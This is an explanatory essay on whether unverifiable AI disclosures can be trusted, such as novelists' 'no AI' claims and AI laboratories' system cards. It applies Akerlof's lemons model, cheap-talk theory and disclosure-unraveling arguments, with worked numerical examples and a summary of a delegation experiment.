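# Does voluntary honesty about AI survive when disclosures cannot be verified?

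## What is an AI disclosure, and when can it not be verified?

An AI disclosure is a statement by a maker or seller about whether or how they used artificial intelligence, or by an AI developer about its own models and safety practice. Novelists make such statements to publishers, employees to managers, companies to investors, and AI laboratories to governments and the public. Some are easy to check, but many are unverifiable, meaning that the audience cannot establish whether they are true with reasonable effort or expense, either before or after relying on them. An unverifiable claim may be true, but the audience cannot tell it from a false one. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to used cars, medical treatment and food.

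### An author's claim and a laboratory's claim

Thélyson Orélien, a Quebec writer, published a first novel about a Haitian refugee's journey to Canada. He repeatedly assured his publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, that he had never used AI to create the book, according to the publisher's statement in La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026). In September 2026 a social media account, citing the AI-text detector Pangram, alleged that excerpts of the book were almost entirely AI-written.

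According to the Canadian Press' *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (2026), Boréal and Orélien later began to assemble a detailed record of how he wrote the book, but he ended the process after a few weeks. Boréal then ordered an outside analysis of the successive manuscript versions, which found traces of AI in the documents' metadata, and dropped him. Orélien says he used AI for research but maintains that no sentence in the novel came from a machine. Boréal concedes that it does not know how much AI contributed and probably never will.

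So even a publisher with the files, a hired analyst and a strong motive could not settle the matter, and a reader in a bookshop has only the printed pages. To verify a claim of "no AI", an outsider would need dated drafts from the beginning, the edits between them, and some assurance that the author never consulted a chatbot on another device, which no archive can provide.

A claim from an AI laboratory looks more scientific. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for two configurations of one new model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. A system card is a longer version of a model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests, limits and risks. Anthropic states in the card that it evaluated the model for dangerous abilities before release.

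*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what readers need to judge a developer's statement about tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The developer should explain which threat the test represents and what score would rule the danger in or out. It should give a sample question, the number of questions and the grading method. It should name the exact version of the model, describe how hard the testers tried to draw out its full ability, and report how human experts score on the same test. It should also disclose which safeguards were active, because a model that refuses dangerous questions will score low whatever it knows, and that score is little evidence of what happens once someone gets round the refusals.

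A developer could satisfy all of STREAM's checklist and still have run a poor test, because the checklist covers only how the test is reported. Repeating the test is harder still. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Those results depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets, or configurations unavailable through the public interface. The reviewers found similar practices across the industry and rated Anthropic more forthcoming than OpenAI and Google on some points.

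Access to the released model is of limited help in verifying a disclosure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. They could test Fable 5, but some prompts triggered a safeguard. Most evaluators used the programming interface, which returned a refusal for these prompts. They could score the refusal as a failure or send the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 answered these prompts instead, and evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had produced each answer.

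### Who speaks, and which way a lie pays

Disclosures differ in who makes them, in what they are about, and in the direction in which the speaker would gain by lying.

| Speaker | Typical statement | Subject | Tempting falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist or illustrator | "I made this without AI" | Non-use | Hiding AI use |
| Researcher | "I used a chatbot for language editing" | Use | Admitting less than the whole |
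| Employee or freelancer | "This is my own work" | Non-use | Hiding AI use |
| Company seeking investors | "AI runs our product" | Use | Exaggerating AI use |
| AI laboratory | "Our model gives attackers little help" | Quality | Understating danger |
| AI laboratory | "We will publish our test results" | Future conduct | Promising more than it will do |

An audience can judge which part of a disclosure to doubt by considering whether the person making it is tempted to overstate or understate their use of AI. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), an economics paper, ends with a statement that its author used ChatGPT for research assistance and language editing and another program for technical feedback. An academic gains little by inventing such help, so readers can assume the author used at least this much, but they cannot tell whether the author used more.

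A novelist may be tempted to hide the use of AI, but a company seeking investors may be tempted to exaggerate it, a practice called "AI-washing." *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has made this much easier. A company can now produce a sophisticated account of its technology almost as easily without the technology as with it. In crowdfunding, *How to Disclose?* (2026) points out, heavier use of AI can suggest to backers that a project's creators can produce more, but also that they will put in less effort or be more likely to fail to deliver.

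Laboratories want the same document to make a model look both capable and harmless. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases in which companies tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their own results with competitors' outdated scores. They also warn that a developer can understate a model's risks by reporting only the results obtained with its safeguards switched on.

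Nobody can check a statement about future conduct when it is made. McCaslin and colleagues quote a commitment by Anthropic to release key information about the evaluation and deployment of its models, except for sensitive details. An outsider has to wait to see whether the information appears, and even then the company decides what counts as sensitive.

### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a coat in a particular colour, before paying, but has to try an experience good, such as a restaurant meal. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge in normal use and which take extra, costly information to assess. Their example is the removal of an appendix. The patient may feel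 well afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, and only an examination of the organ shows which it was. Products with such qualities are called credence goods. Organic food is a common example, because buyers cannot tell from a carrot's taste how the farmer grew it.

Few products belong wholly to one class. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) recommends applying the terms to a good's attributes instead, which is more useful for AI disclosures. A novel's length is a search attribute, how gripping its plot is is an experience attribute, and whether a person wrote its sentences is a credence attribute. Orélien's book had won one French prize and been nominated for several others before the controversy began, so close reading by literary juries had evidently not settled whether a person wrote it.

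Likewise, users can verify some qualities of an AI model through use but not others. They soon learn whether a chatbot writes good letters, but ordinary use will never show them whether it could help a skilled attacker make a pathogen. Experience would reveal that only if the harm occurred. "AI-powered" software is another mixed case, since customers can see whether it works but often can't tell whether a model or human staff is doing the work.

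Darby and Karni define credence attributes by the cost of verifying them, so an attribute may count as one for some people but not others, and may stop being one over time. An editor who has ten dated drafts can more easily judge whether a person wrote the text than a reader who has none. A detector that could reliably tell from the text alone whether a machine wrote it would let buyers check human authorship before paying.

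### Three obstacles to checking

Sometimes there is no evidence that a writer did not use AI, because working without it leaves no trace of its own. *Quebec publishing house stands by author amid AI allegations* (Glorieux, 2026) reports that Boréal said it could not independently verify the history of Orélien's manuscript before 12 September 2025, when the publisher received it. Orélien says that he finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. A copy reliably dated to that year would be strong evidence in his favour. But an honest writer may not have kept early drafts, and a dishonest one can retype a chatbot's text so that the file looks like their own work.

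In other cases, the evidence exists but only one party holds it. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, who denies using AI to write her novel *Wild Horse Country*, says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. She could show these to an expert. AI laboratories hold far more evidence than any novelist, and they have a legitimate reason to withhold some of it, because a published test question about pathogens might help someone make a pathogen. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body and publish that body's statement in the model card.

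*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with chosen outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. In a September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that external testing by METR, an independent evaluator, had produced findings consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. The public then has the word of two parties instead of one. How much METR's word adds depends on the access it had and on what it stands to lose by being wrong.

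The remaining obstacle is vague wording, which can prevent verification even when every file is available. The *Content Guidelines* of Amazon KDP, Amazon's self-publishing service, distinguish "AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. Text created by an AI tool is AI-generated, even if the author edits it substantially. Text the author created is AI-assisted if the author used AI to refine it or to brainstorm beforehand.

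The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, uses a different standard for the "Human Authored" mark it licenses for books. Its *Human Authored FAQ* allows only a trifling amount of AI-generated text, so a writer may use AI to correct spelling but not to rewrite full sentences. If a novelist writes every chapter herself and then asks a chatbot to polish the prose throughout, her book is AI-assisted under Amazon's definitions and she has nothing to declare, but it is ineligible for the Guild's mark. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes a third standard, from a planned certification scheme called Authortegrity, which would accept a book as human-authored if people had created at least half of it. The claim "a human wrote this" can therefore be true under one of these definitions and false under another, even when everyone agrees on what the author did.

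Each obstacle needs its own remedy, because defining "assisted" more clearly won't recover a lost draft, and an author who shows an inspector all her files still needs to know what the word means.

### Rules that require a statement nobody checks

Many AI disclosures are voluntary, including the Guild's mark and much of what laboratories publish about their tests. Others are compulsory. Since 6 September 2023, Amazon has required authors to declare AI-generated content when they publish or republish a book, as The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content* reported. Amazon says it enforces its content guidelines with automated tools and human reviewers, and that it may ask for more information about a book. Still, Amazon usually does not know whether a book contains AI-generated content, while the author does.

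A compulsory statement of this kind depends on voluntary honesty almost as much as an optional one, because the author still chooses which box to tick. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from a seller of AI writing software, reports that Coral Hart advises authors who use AI not to disclose it. Hart says that she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names. Amazon's rule was in force when she gave the advice.

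Contracts have the same weakness. The publisher Tor had clauses forbidding AI in both its agreement with the novelist Ilona Andrews, the pen name of a married couple, and the agreement for their cover art, but the finished cover contained AI-generated imagery. Two artists flagged it in Instagram comments, according to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI despite no-AI clauses* (2026). The couple now plan to request the project files for all the art they commission. Unlike another signed promise, the files would give them evidence that otherwise stays with the artist.

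The Authors Guild argues that self-certification is more than an honour system. It says authors have always given publishers warranties that their work is original, and publishers sign without verifying them because a false warranty carries legal liability. This is partly right. A rule or contract fixes a definition, treats a convenient omission as a false statement, and increases the penalty for being caught. But it does not make anyone more likely to be caught, and even a large penalty is a weak deterrent if it is almost never imposed.

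### Senders and receivers

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another, has terms for all of these cases. A sender knows something and chooses a message. A receiver hears the message, forms a belief and acts on it. In an equilibrium, no one could do better by changing only their own behaviour, and the receiver's beliefs fit what senders do.

Suppose 100 novelists each offer one book. Sixty wrote alone and 40 used AI. Readers know these totals but cannot tell the books apart. They will pay $10 for a book they are sure was written without AI and $6 for one they are sure was written with it. If everybody tells the truth, the AI users earn $6 each. Any one of them could claim to have used no AI and earn $10, so universal honesty is not an equilibrium.

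If all 100 authors say "no AI", readers learn nothing and pay for the average book, which is worth 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $6 = $8.40. An AI user who admits it gets only $6, so nobody does. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because honest and dishonest authors give the same message. The 60 truthful authors each lose $1.60, which may in time drive some of them out of the market.

Now suppose that a lie costs the liar $5, through a bad conscience or the risk of discovery. An AI user who says "no AI" to readers who believe it nets $5, which is less than the $6 for admitting the truth. The AI users therefore admit it, the others say "no AI", and readers can rely on both statements. This outcome is called separating because different kinds of sender give different messages. Streb and Torrens (2012) model conscience directly in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals* by assuming that people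 care about what they say as well as what they get.

Real audiences mostly face a mixture of honest and dishonest senders. If only ten of the 40 AI users are unwilling to lie, 90 authors say "no AI" and 60 of them are telling the truth. The statement raises a reader's confidence from 60 to 67 per cent and the price to about $8.67, so it carries some information, though less than its wording suggests. Audiences may even hold the statement against the person who makes it. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reasons that where people think AI use is common and useful, they may take a worker's "I didn't use it" for a suspicious denial, but would give the worker credit if they had seen the work done without AI.

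Laboratories are in the same position as the novelists, and governments and customers are in the same position as the readers. A laboratory that tested its model thoroughly and one that tested it superficially can both publish "we tested for dangerous abilities". Pooling here does not require a lie. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) warns that developers can curate voluntary model cards selectively, and a careless laboratory can publish only its reassuring results without writing anything false.

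## What happens to a market when anyone can claim "no AI"?

When every author says "no AI", readers pay an average price, which may drive some truthful authors out of the market. How many leave depends on what a book costs them to write and whether they are willing to use AI themselves. The economist George Akerlof studied the underlying problem in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example.

### Akerlof's used cars

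Someone who has driven a car for a year or two has a good idea of how reliable it is, but a buyer does not, so bad cars, known as "lemons", sell for the same price as good ones. Akerlof pointed out in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that the owner of a good car therefore cannot get what it is worth and may keep it. The cars left on sale are then worse on average, so buyers lower their offers and more owners of decent cars withdraw. Economists call this a lemons market. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

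In Akerlof's most extreme example, nobody trades. The quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car would be sold if buyers could see its quality. If the price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. Lowering the price removes the best cars still on offer, and raising it to 2 brings in every car, but in both cases the average car on offer is still worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer.

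Akerlof compared this to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, but he noted that people who spend a debased coin and hoard a sound one can presumably tell them apart, while a car buyer can't tell a good car from a bad one. He also concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the loss of honest business that dishonest sellers drive out of existence.

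### A market for novels

Akerlof's argument applies to AI only if buyers cannot tell human work from AI work, and mostly they can't. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that people on average do not distinguish the two reliably better than chance, and that evaluators often judged AI-written documents to be better. So a reader who pays extra for a human-written novel is probably paying for its origin rather than better prose, and a reader who cares only about the prose loses nothing if the claim is false.

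Suppose readers value a human-written novel at $10 and an AI-written one at $4. The human novel costs its author $7 to produce, mostly in time, and the AI novel costs $1. Let h be the share of sellers who write their own books, and suppose readers know h. Since every seller claims "no AI", readers expect a book to be worth 10h + 4(1 − h) = 4 + 6h dollars, and competition among readers pushes the price up to that amount. Human authors cover their costs only if 4 + 6h is at least 7, so h must be at least 0.5.

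| Share of human authors (h) | Price | Human author's profit | AI user's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $7.60 | $0.60 | $6.60 |
| 0.5 | $7.00 | $0 | $6.00 |
| 0.4 | $6.40 | −$0.60 | $5.40 |
| 0, after human authors leave | $4.00 | none | $3.00 |

If 40 of 100 sellers are human and the price is $6.40, each human author loses 60 cents per book and leaves the market. Readers then know that every remaining book is AI-written, and the price falls to $4.

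Economists measure the damage by the surplus lost, where a book's surplus is what it is worth to its reader minus what it cost to make. Each human novel yields $3 of surplus ($10 − $7), and so does each AI novel ($4 − $1). If readers could tell the books apart, 100 books would yield $300. After the human authors leave, the remaining 60 AI novels yield $180. The other $120 is lost because 40 human novels go unsold, even though readers would have bought them at a price their authors would have accepted. The AI users earn $5.40 each while the human authors are still there, but afterwards they earn $3, the same as if they had admitted using AI.

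With 60 human authors out of 100, nobody leaves and the total surplus remains $300, but false claims shift $144 from the human authors to the 40 AI users. Each human author earns 60 cents, compared with $3 under honest disclosure.

Real authors have different costs, so even a market that starts with a human majority can fail in stages. Suppose that 20 of the 60 human authors need $8 to cover their costs, 20 need $7.20 and 20 need $6.50. At a price of $7.60, the authors who need $8 leave first, and they are the ones who put the most time into a book. Half the remaining sellers are human, so the price drops to $7 and the authors who need $7.20 leave. Now only a third are human, so the price drops to $6 and the last 20 leave too.

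### When authors can switch to AI

An author can save work by using AI for the next book while still claiming not to, whereas the owner of a good car cannot save money by turning it into a lemon. Akerlof anticipated this problem in his introduction, where he wrote that sellers have an incentive to offer poor quality when buyers judge a product by the average of its group. Most of the reward for good quality then goes to the group and not to the seller who provides it.

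In the market for novels, every author who claims "no AI" receives 4 + 6h dollars. Writing by hand costs $7, which leaves a profit of 6h − 3 dollars, while using AI costs $1, which leaves 6h + 3. The false claim therefore earns $6 more than the true one at every value of h. It also earns more than admitting AI use, which earns $3, as long as some authors still write by hand and keep the price above $4.

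Even an author who refuses to lie has a reason to switch to AI. When 90 per cent of authors write by hand, writing by hand earns $2.40, using AI and admitting it earns $3, and using AI and denying it earns $8.40. Writing by hand earns as much as using AI and admitting it only if every other author also writes by hand, and in that case using AI and denying it earns $9.

So the share of human authors falls to zero from any starting point. This is worse than the original lemons problem, in which human writing survived if at least half the sellers were human. Authors switch to AI because each bears very little of the loss they cause. If one of 100 authors switches, h falls by 0.01 and the price by 6 cents. That author saves $6 and loses 6 cents, a net gain of $5.94. The other 99 lose 6 cents each, also $5.94 in total.

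With these numbers, the switch leaves total surplus unchanged, since both methods yield $3 a book. Readers who wanted human-written novels can no longer buy them, but they have also stopped paying for them. The switch is wasteful only if human writing creates more surplus than AI writing. If human writing cost $6 instead of $7, each human novel would yield $4, and every switch would destroy $1. Authors would still switch, because each would save $5. Their gain depends only on the difference in cost, while the social loss also depends on how much readers value human writing.

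The costs in the example should include everything an author cares about. A novelist who loves the work may prefer to write by hand at any price, and conscience, reputation or the risk of a penalty may deter others from lying. The decline will continue unless something like this restrains authors.

### How honest can cheap talk be?

The "no AI" claim in this market is cheap talk, meaning a message that is free to send, cannot be checked and binds nobody. Cheap talk can still be informative. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the receiver can believe more of it when the sender's interests are closer to the receiver's. In their model, the sender knows a fact that can take any value along a scale, and the receiver's action affects them both.

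There is always an equilibrium in which the message carries no information, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. The sender has no reason to make messages informative if the receiver ignores them, and the receiver is right to ignore them if they are unrelated to the facts, so neither can improve matters alone. If sender and receiver want exactly the same action, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reports the exact truth. Crawford and Sobel worked out what happens when the two sides' interests only partly align, where the sender can be truthful but only in rough terms.

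Suppose a writer drafts a report partly with a chatbot and sends it to an editor with a note about how much of the text is AI-generated. The true share is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The editor wants to set a level of checking, also from 0 to 1, equal to this share. The writer's name is on the report, so she wants 0.1 more checking than the editor does. This difference is called the bias, usually written b. Each of them suffers a loss equal to the square of the gap between the actual level of checking and the level they want.

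The writer cannot credibly give an exact figure. If the editor believed the figures, a writer whose true share was 0.4 would report 0.5 and get the amount of checking she wanted. An editor who expected this would subtract 0.1, and the writer would then add 0.2.

She can, however, credibly say either "a little" or "a lot", if the editor understands "a little" to mean a share below 0.3. The editor assumes the average of the range she names and sets the level of checking to match, at 0.15 for "a little" (0 to 0.3) and 0.65 for "a lot" (0.3 to 1). A writer whose true share is 0.3 would like a level of 0.4, which is 0.25 from both, so she does not mind which she says. With a share of 0.2 she would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "a little". With a share of 0.5 she would like 0.6 and truthfully says "a lot".

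Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT, derives that each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias (4b), because the sender must be indifferent at every boundary. With a bias of 0.1 the difference is 0.4, which gives two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7. Three ranges would not fit, because even if the lowest had zero length, the others would need 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. The number of usable statements falls quickly as the bias grows.

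| Bias (b) | Most statements the writer can credibly distinguish | Boundaries between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none, so the note carries no information |

With a bias of 0.1, even two statements reduce the editor's average squared error by 63 per cent compared with having no note. The writer benefits as well, and both would prefer a more exact note if she could make it believable, so her temptation to exaggerate hurts her too. She wants to push the editor towards the high end of the scale, and the statements are more precise at the low end. If she wanted less checking than the editor did, "a lot" would be more precise than "a little".

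Crawford and Sobel's original proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected, but the theorem was right.

### A seller's label

The writer and the editor both want an accurate report, and both want more checking when more of the text came from a chatbot. A novelist selling a book doesn't share that interest with her readers. She wants them to believe "no AI" whether or not it is true, because the belief raises the price by the same amount either way. Wolitzky gives this as a case in which every equilibrium is uninformative, because the sender wants the receiver to choose the same one of two actions whatever the facts. If one label persuaded more readers to buy than another, every author would use it, and it would soon stop persuading readers.

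The same words can work in one setting and fail in another, depending on the writer's incentives. An editor can use the note "I drafted section three with a chatbot" to plan the fact-checking. If the editor pays freelancers more for text written without AI, the note affects the freelancer's pay and becomes a seller's label. In *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at Columbia University, Dean (2017) remarks that the words in cheap-talk models are pure convention and that the names of football teams would work just as well. Likewise, "no AI" informs readers only if authors who used AI tend to say something else.

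A seller may still be believable when comparing two of her own products. Wolitzky presents an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer wants at most one. The value of each good to the buyer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects either good to be worth 0.5 and buys half the time. If the seller truthfully says which good is better, the buyer expects it to be worth two thirds and buys two thirds of the time. The seller has no reason to lie, because she earns the same from either sale.

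By this reasoning, a publisher might credibly say which of two novels involved less AI, even though nobody should believe its claim that neither involved any. But this honesty is fragile, because a publisher that earned slightly more on one novel would recommend that one. Wolitzky himself questions whether such equilibria survive small changes in what the seller wants.

### An experiment with unreliable AI systems

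In all these models, buyers know how common bad products are and respond correctly. *When Life Gives You AI*, by Alexander Erlei of the University of Göttingen and five co-authors, tested whether people do this. The products were AI systems, some good and some bad, and the buyers were 330 people recruited online. Each participant made ten decisions about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence.

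Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and lemons 15 per cent. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55 per cent of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Participants did not know this number in advance, but they knew it stayed the same. After each decision, they saw whether the answer was correct.

The researchers tested each of these three markets with two levels of disclosure. Without disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they could hover over a system to see its accuracy score, which was either about 65 or about 90 per cent. All good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, which did well in tests but badly in use because of poor training data. Participants could therefore be sure that a low-scoring system was a lemon, but not that a high-scoring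 one was good. A seventh group faced nine lemons and one good system with full disclosure, which showed both the accuracy score and the quality of the training data, so participants could identify the good system with certainty.

Erlei and colleagues compared participants with a Bayesian benchmark, a person who draws the correct conclusions from the available information and cares only about average earnings. In the market with six lemons, for example, a system picked at random has a 40 per cent chance of being good. Six systems have high scores, and four of these are good, so avoiding low scores raises the chance to 67 per cent. Compared with deciding alone, delegating to a system picked at random loses an average of 3 coins per decision, while avoiding low scores gains an average of 3.

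| Lemons among the ten systems | Benchmark without scores | Benchmark with accuracy scores | Decisions that participants delegated, both groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Delegate | Delegate | 60% |
| 6 | Decide alone | Delegate | 48% |
| 9 | Decide alone | Decide alone | 33% |

Participants relied on AI less as lemons became more common, as the theory predicts, but they adjusted far too little. When lemons were rare, they refused help in 40 per cent of decisions. When nine systems out of ten were lemons, they still delegated a third of the time. Some refusals were reasonable, since a participant who was very good at a task could do better alone. But participants also overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates barely improved over the 30 rounds.

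The accuracy scores changed which systems people chose but did not significantly change how often they delegated. With three lemons in the market, participants who saw the scores earned about 36 coins more over ten decisions than those who did not. With six lemons they earned 24 more, and with nine the difference was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins in that last market. Participants could then see which system would be right nine times out of ten, but they still delegated only 58 per cent of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment, nearly a fifth of what they could have earned by always delegating. The researchers suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and a lingering distrust of AI may explain this.

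The simple lemons story therefore fits only partly. Lemons lowered demand, but demand did not collapse where it should have, and it was too weak where good systems were plentiful. If readers misjudged the market for novels in the same way, the price would not follow the true share of human authors. If the true share were 0.4 but readers believed it was 0.5, they would pay $7, and human authors would just cover their costs and stay. If the true share were 0.6 but readers believed it was 0.45, they would pay $6.70, and human authors would leave a market that could have supported them.

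The experiment had no real sellers, so it does not show how sellers would react. Prices were fixed, no system could leave the market, and nobody could choose to offer a lemon. The accuracy scores were also always truthful, so the study tests how people use honest but incomplete disclosure, not how they cope with lies. If sellers could write their own labels, those with lemons would give them high scores too. In the market with six lemons, a participant's chance of picking a good system would then fall from 67 per cent to 40, the same as with no scores.

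## Does staying silent give users of AI away?

In Erlei's experiment, the AI systems' accuracy scores could not be withheld, but real sellers choose what to show. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that when sellers can prove what they disclose, buyers will assume that a silent seller has something to hide. Every seller with a better result than the worst will therefore publish it. Economists call this collapse of secrecy unraveling. If the argument held for AI, silence alone would reveal which authors had used it and which laboratories' models had done badly in tests.

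### Three developers and a certificate

Suppose three AI developers run the same safety test on their models and score 90, 60 and 30. Each has an unforgeable certificate of its score. Customers know the three scores but not which developer earned which, and they will pay $1 for every point they expect. If all three stay silent, customers expect the average of 60 points from each and pay each developer $60.

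The developer with 90 points can get $90 by publishing its certificate. The two silent developers then have an average score of 45, so customers offer them $45. The developer with 60 points now gains $15 by publishing. That leaves only the developer with 30 points, and customers who follow the reasoning will pay $30 to anyone who stays silent. The last developer therefore gets $30 whether or not it publishes.

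Without certificates, each developer can only assert a score. If customers believed these claims, all three developers would claim 90. Customers therefore ignore the claims and pay each developer $60. The best developer receives $30 less than it would with certificates, and the worst receives $30 more.

Grossman's example was a box that may hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may be vague about the number but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The argument works even for a monopolist whom buyers have never dealt with, because they only need to understand his motives.

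Milgrom imagined a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, who can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman reveals everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only a few pieces of data. The salesman then shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

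This second version fits a page of benchmark scores fairly well. Suppose a developer has run ten tests and advertises scores of 95, 92 and 88. A reader who knows there were ten tests should conclude that the other seven scores are no higher than 88. If scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, those seven should average about 44, and all ten about 58. A reader who thinks the developer ran only three tests will put the average at 92.

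### Who holds the proof?

The argument holds only if the sender has evidence that proves the claim, disclosing it is easy, the audience is sceptical, and it is common knowledge that the sender has the evidence. AI disclosures seldom meet all four conditions.

| Condition | A novelist who used no AI | A laboratory whose model did well in safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Provable evidence | Weak: drafts help, but they cannot rule out a chatbot on another device | Partial: results exist, but outsiders often cannot repeat the tests |
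| Cheap disclosure | Only for authors who kept records from the start | Not where the details would help competitors or attackers |
| Sceptical audience | Varies from reader to reader | More likely among specialists than among ordinary users |
| Common knowledge that the evidence exists | No: many honest writers keep no drafts | Partial: outsiders know that laboratories run tests, but not always which ones |

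Grossman gave the example of a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, a claim that is hard to verify mainly because "best" is too vague. A novelist's claim to have used no AI can be precise, but readers still have nothing to inspect to verify it.

An admission of AI use is much easier to believe than a denial. An author who used AI can produce the chat logs, and she will rarely need to, because people seldom invent a fact that lowers the price of their own book. Unraveling starts when the sellers with the best product prove that they have it. Where readers pay more for human writing, those sellers are the authors who didn't use AI, and they can't prove it. Authors who did use AI have evidence of it but don't want to show it.

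In the earlier market for novels, readers valued a human-written book at $10 and an AI-written one at $4. If 60 of 100 authors write by hand and all 100 stay silent, each book sells for $7.60. An AI user who admits it gets $4, so self-interest never starts an unraveling. Suppose half of the 40 AI users admit it out of conscience. Sixty of the 80 silent authors are then human, and the price of a book without a declaration rises to $8.50. The remaining AI users gain $4.50 by staying silent, up from $3.60. Each honest admission therefore makes silence more attractive to the remaining AI users, whereas each disclosure among the three developers made it less attractive.

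The situation is different when the audience wants AI, because a company whose product really runs on a model can demonstrate this to investors, who may reasonably wonder about a rival that declines to. Laboratories with good test results also hold the evidence themselves, so unraveling is more likely with model evaluations than with novels.

### Silence from people who have nothing to show

In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom acknowledged that this assumption was extreme and suggested a model in which the buyer does not know how much data the salesman has, but he did not work that model out. The economist Ronald Dye took up the idea in 1985. As Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu explain in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), Dye reasoned that some senders have no information and cannot prove it, so a sender with bad news can pass for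 one of them.

Suppose there are three more developers who never ran the test, and that their models would also have averaged 60. The developers with scores of 90 and 60 publish. The silent group consists of the three untested developers and the one with 30 points, so its average is (60 + 60 + 60 + 30) ÷ 4 = 52.5. The worst developer therefore gets $52.50 instead of $30, while the untested developers lose $7.50 each. If customers learned who had run the test, the developer with 30 points could no longer pass as untested.

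Missing drafts have the same effect on authors. Suppose 30 of the 60 human novelists kept records good enough to convince readers. They publish the records and get $10 a book. The silent group now contains 30 human authors and 40 AI users, so the price there drops from $7.60 to $6.57. Writing a novel by hand cost $7 in the earlier example, so the honest authors without records lose money and leave the market. Only AI users are still silent, and their price falls to $4. Silence now gives them away, but only because those honest authors have left.

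### When disclosure is expensive

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 offered a different explanation for silence. The sender may have to pay for verification, or may suffer when competitors and regulators read the result. Suppose publishing costs each of the original three developers $20. The best one still publishes and keeps $70. The middle one would keep only $40, less than the $45 it gets by staying silent, so it says nothing and can't be told apart from the worst developer.

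If publishing costs $10 instead, the middle developer publishes and keeps $50, and a silent developer again gets $30. Bertomeu and colleagues make the general point, criticising the common claim that disclosure costs imply concealment. Some costs are too small to stop the process, and a sender may accept even a large cost to avoid being mistaken for someone with a disastrous result.

Disclosure can also depend on what customers expect. If publishing costs $20 and customers already assume the worst, offering silent developers only $30, the middle developer would rather publish and keep $40. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium too. To choose between such equilibria, Bertomeu and colleagues propose selecting the one in which silent developers receive the highest price. This rule rejects full disclosure whenever an equilibrium with secrecy also exists.

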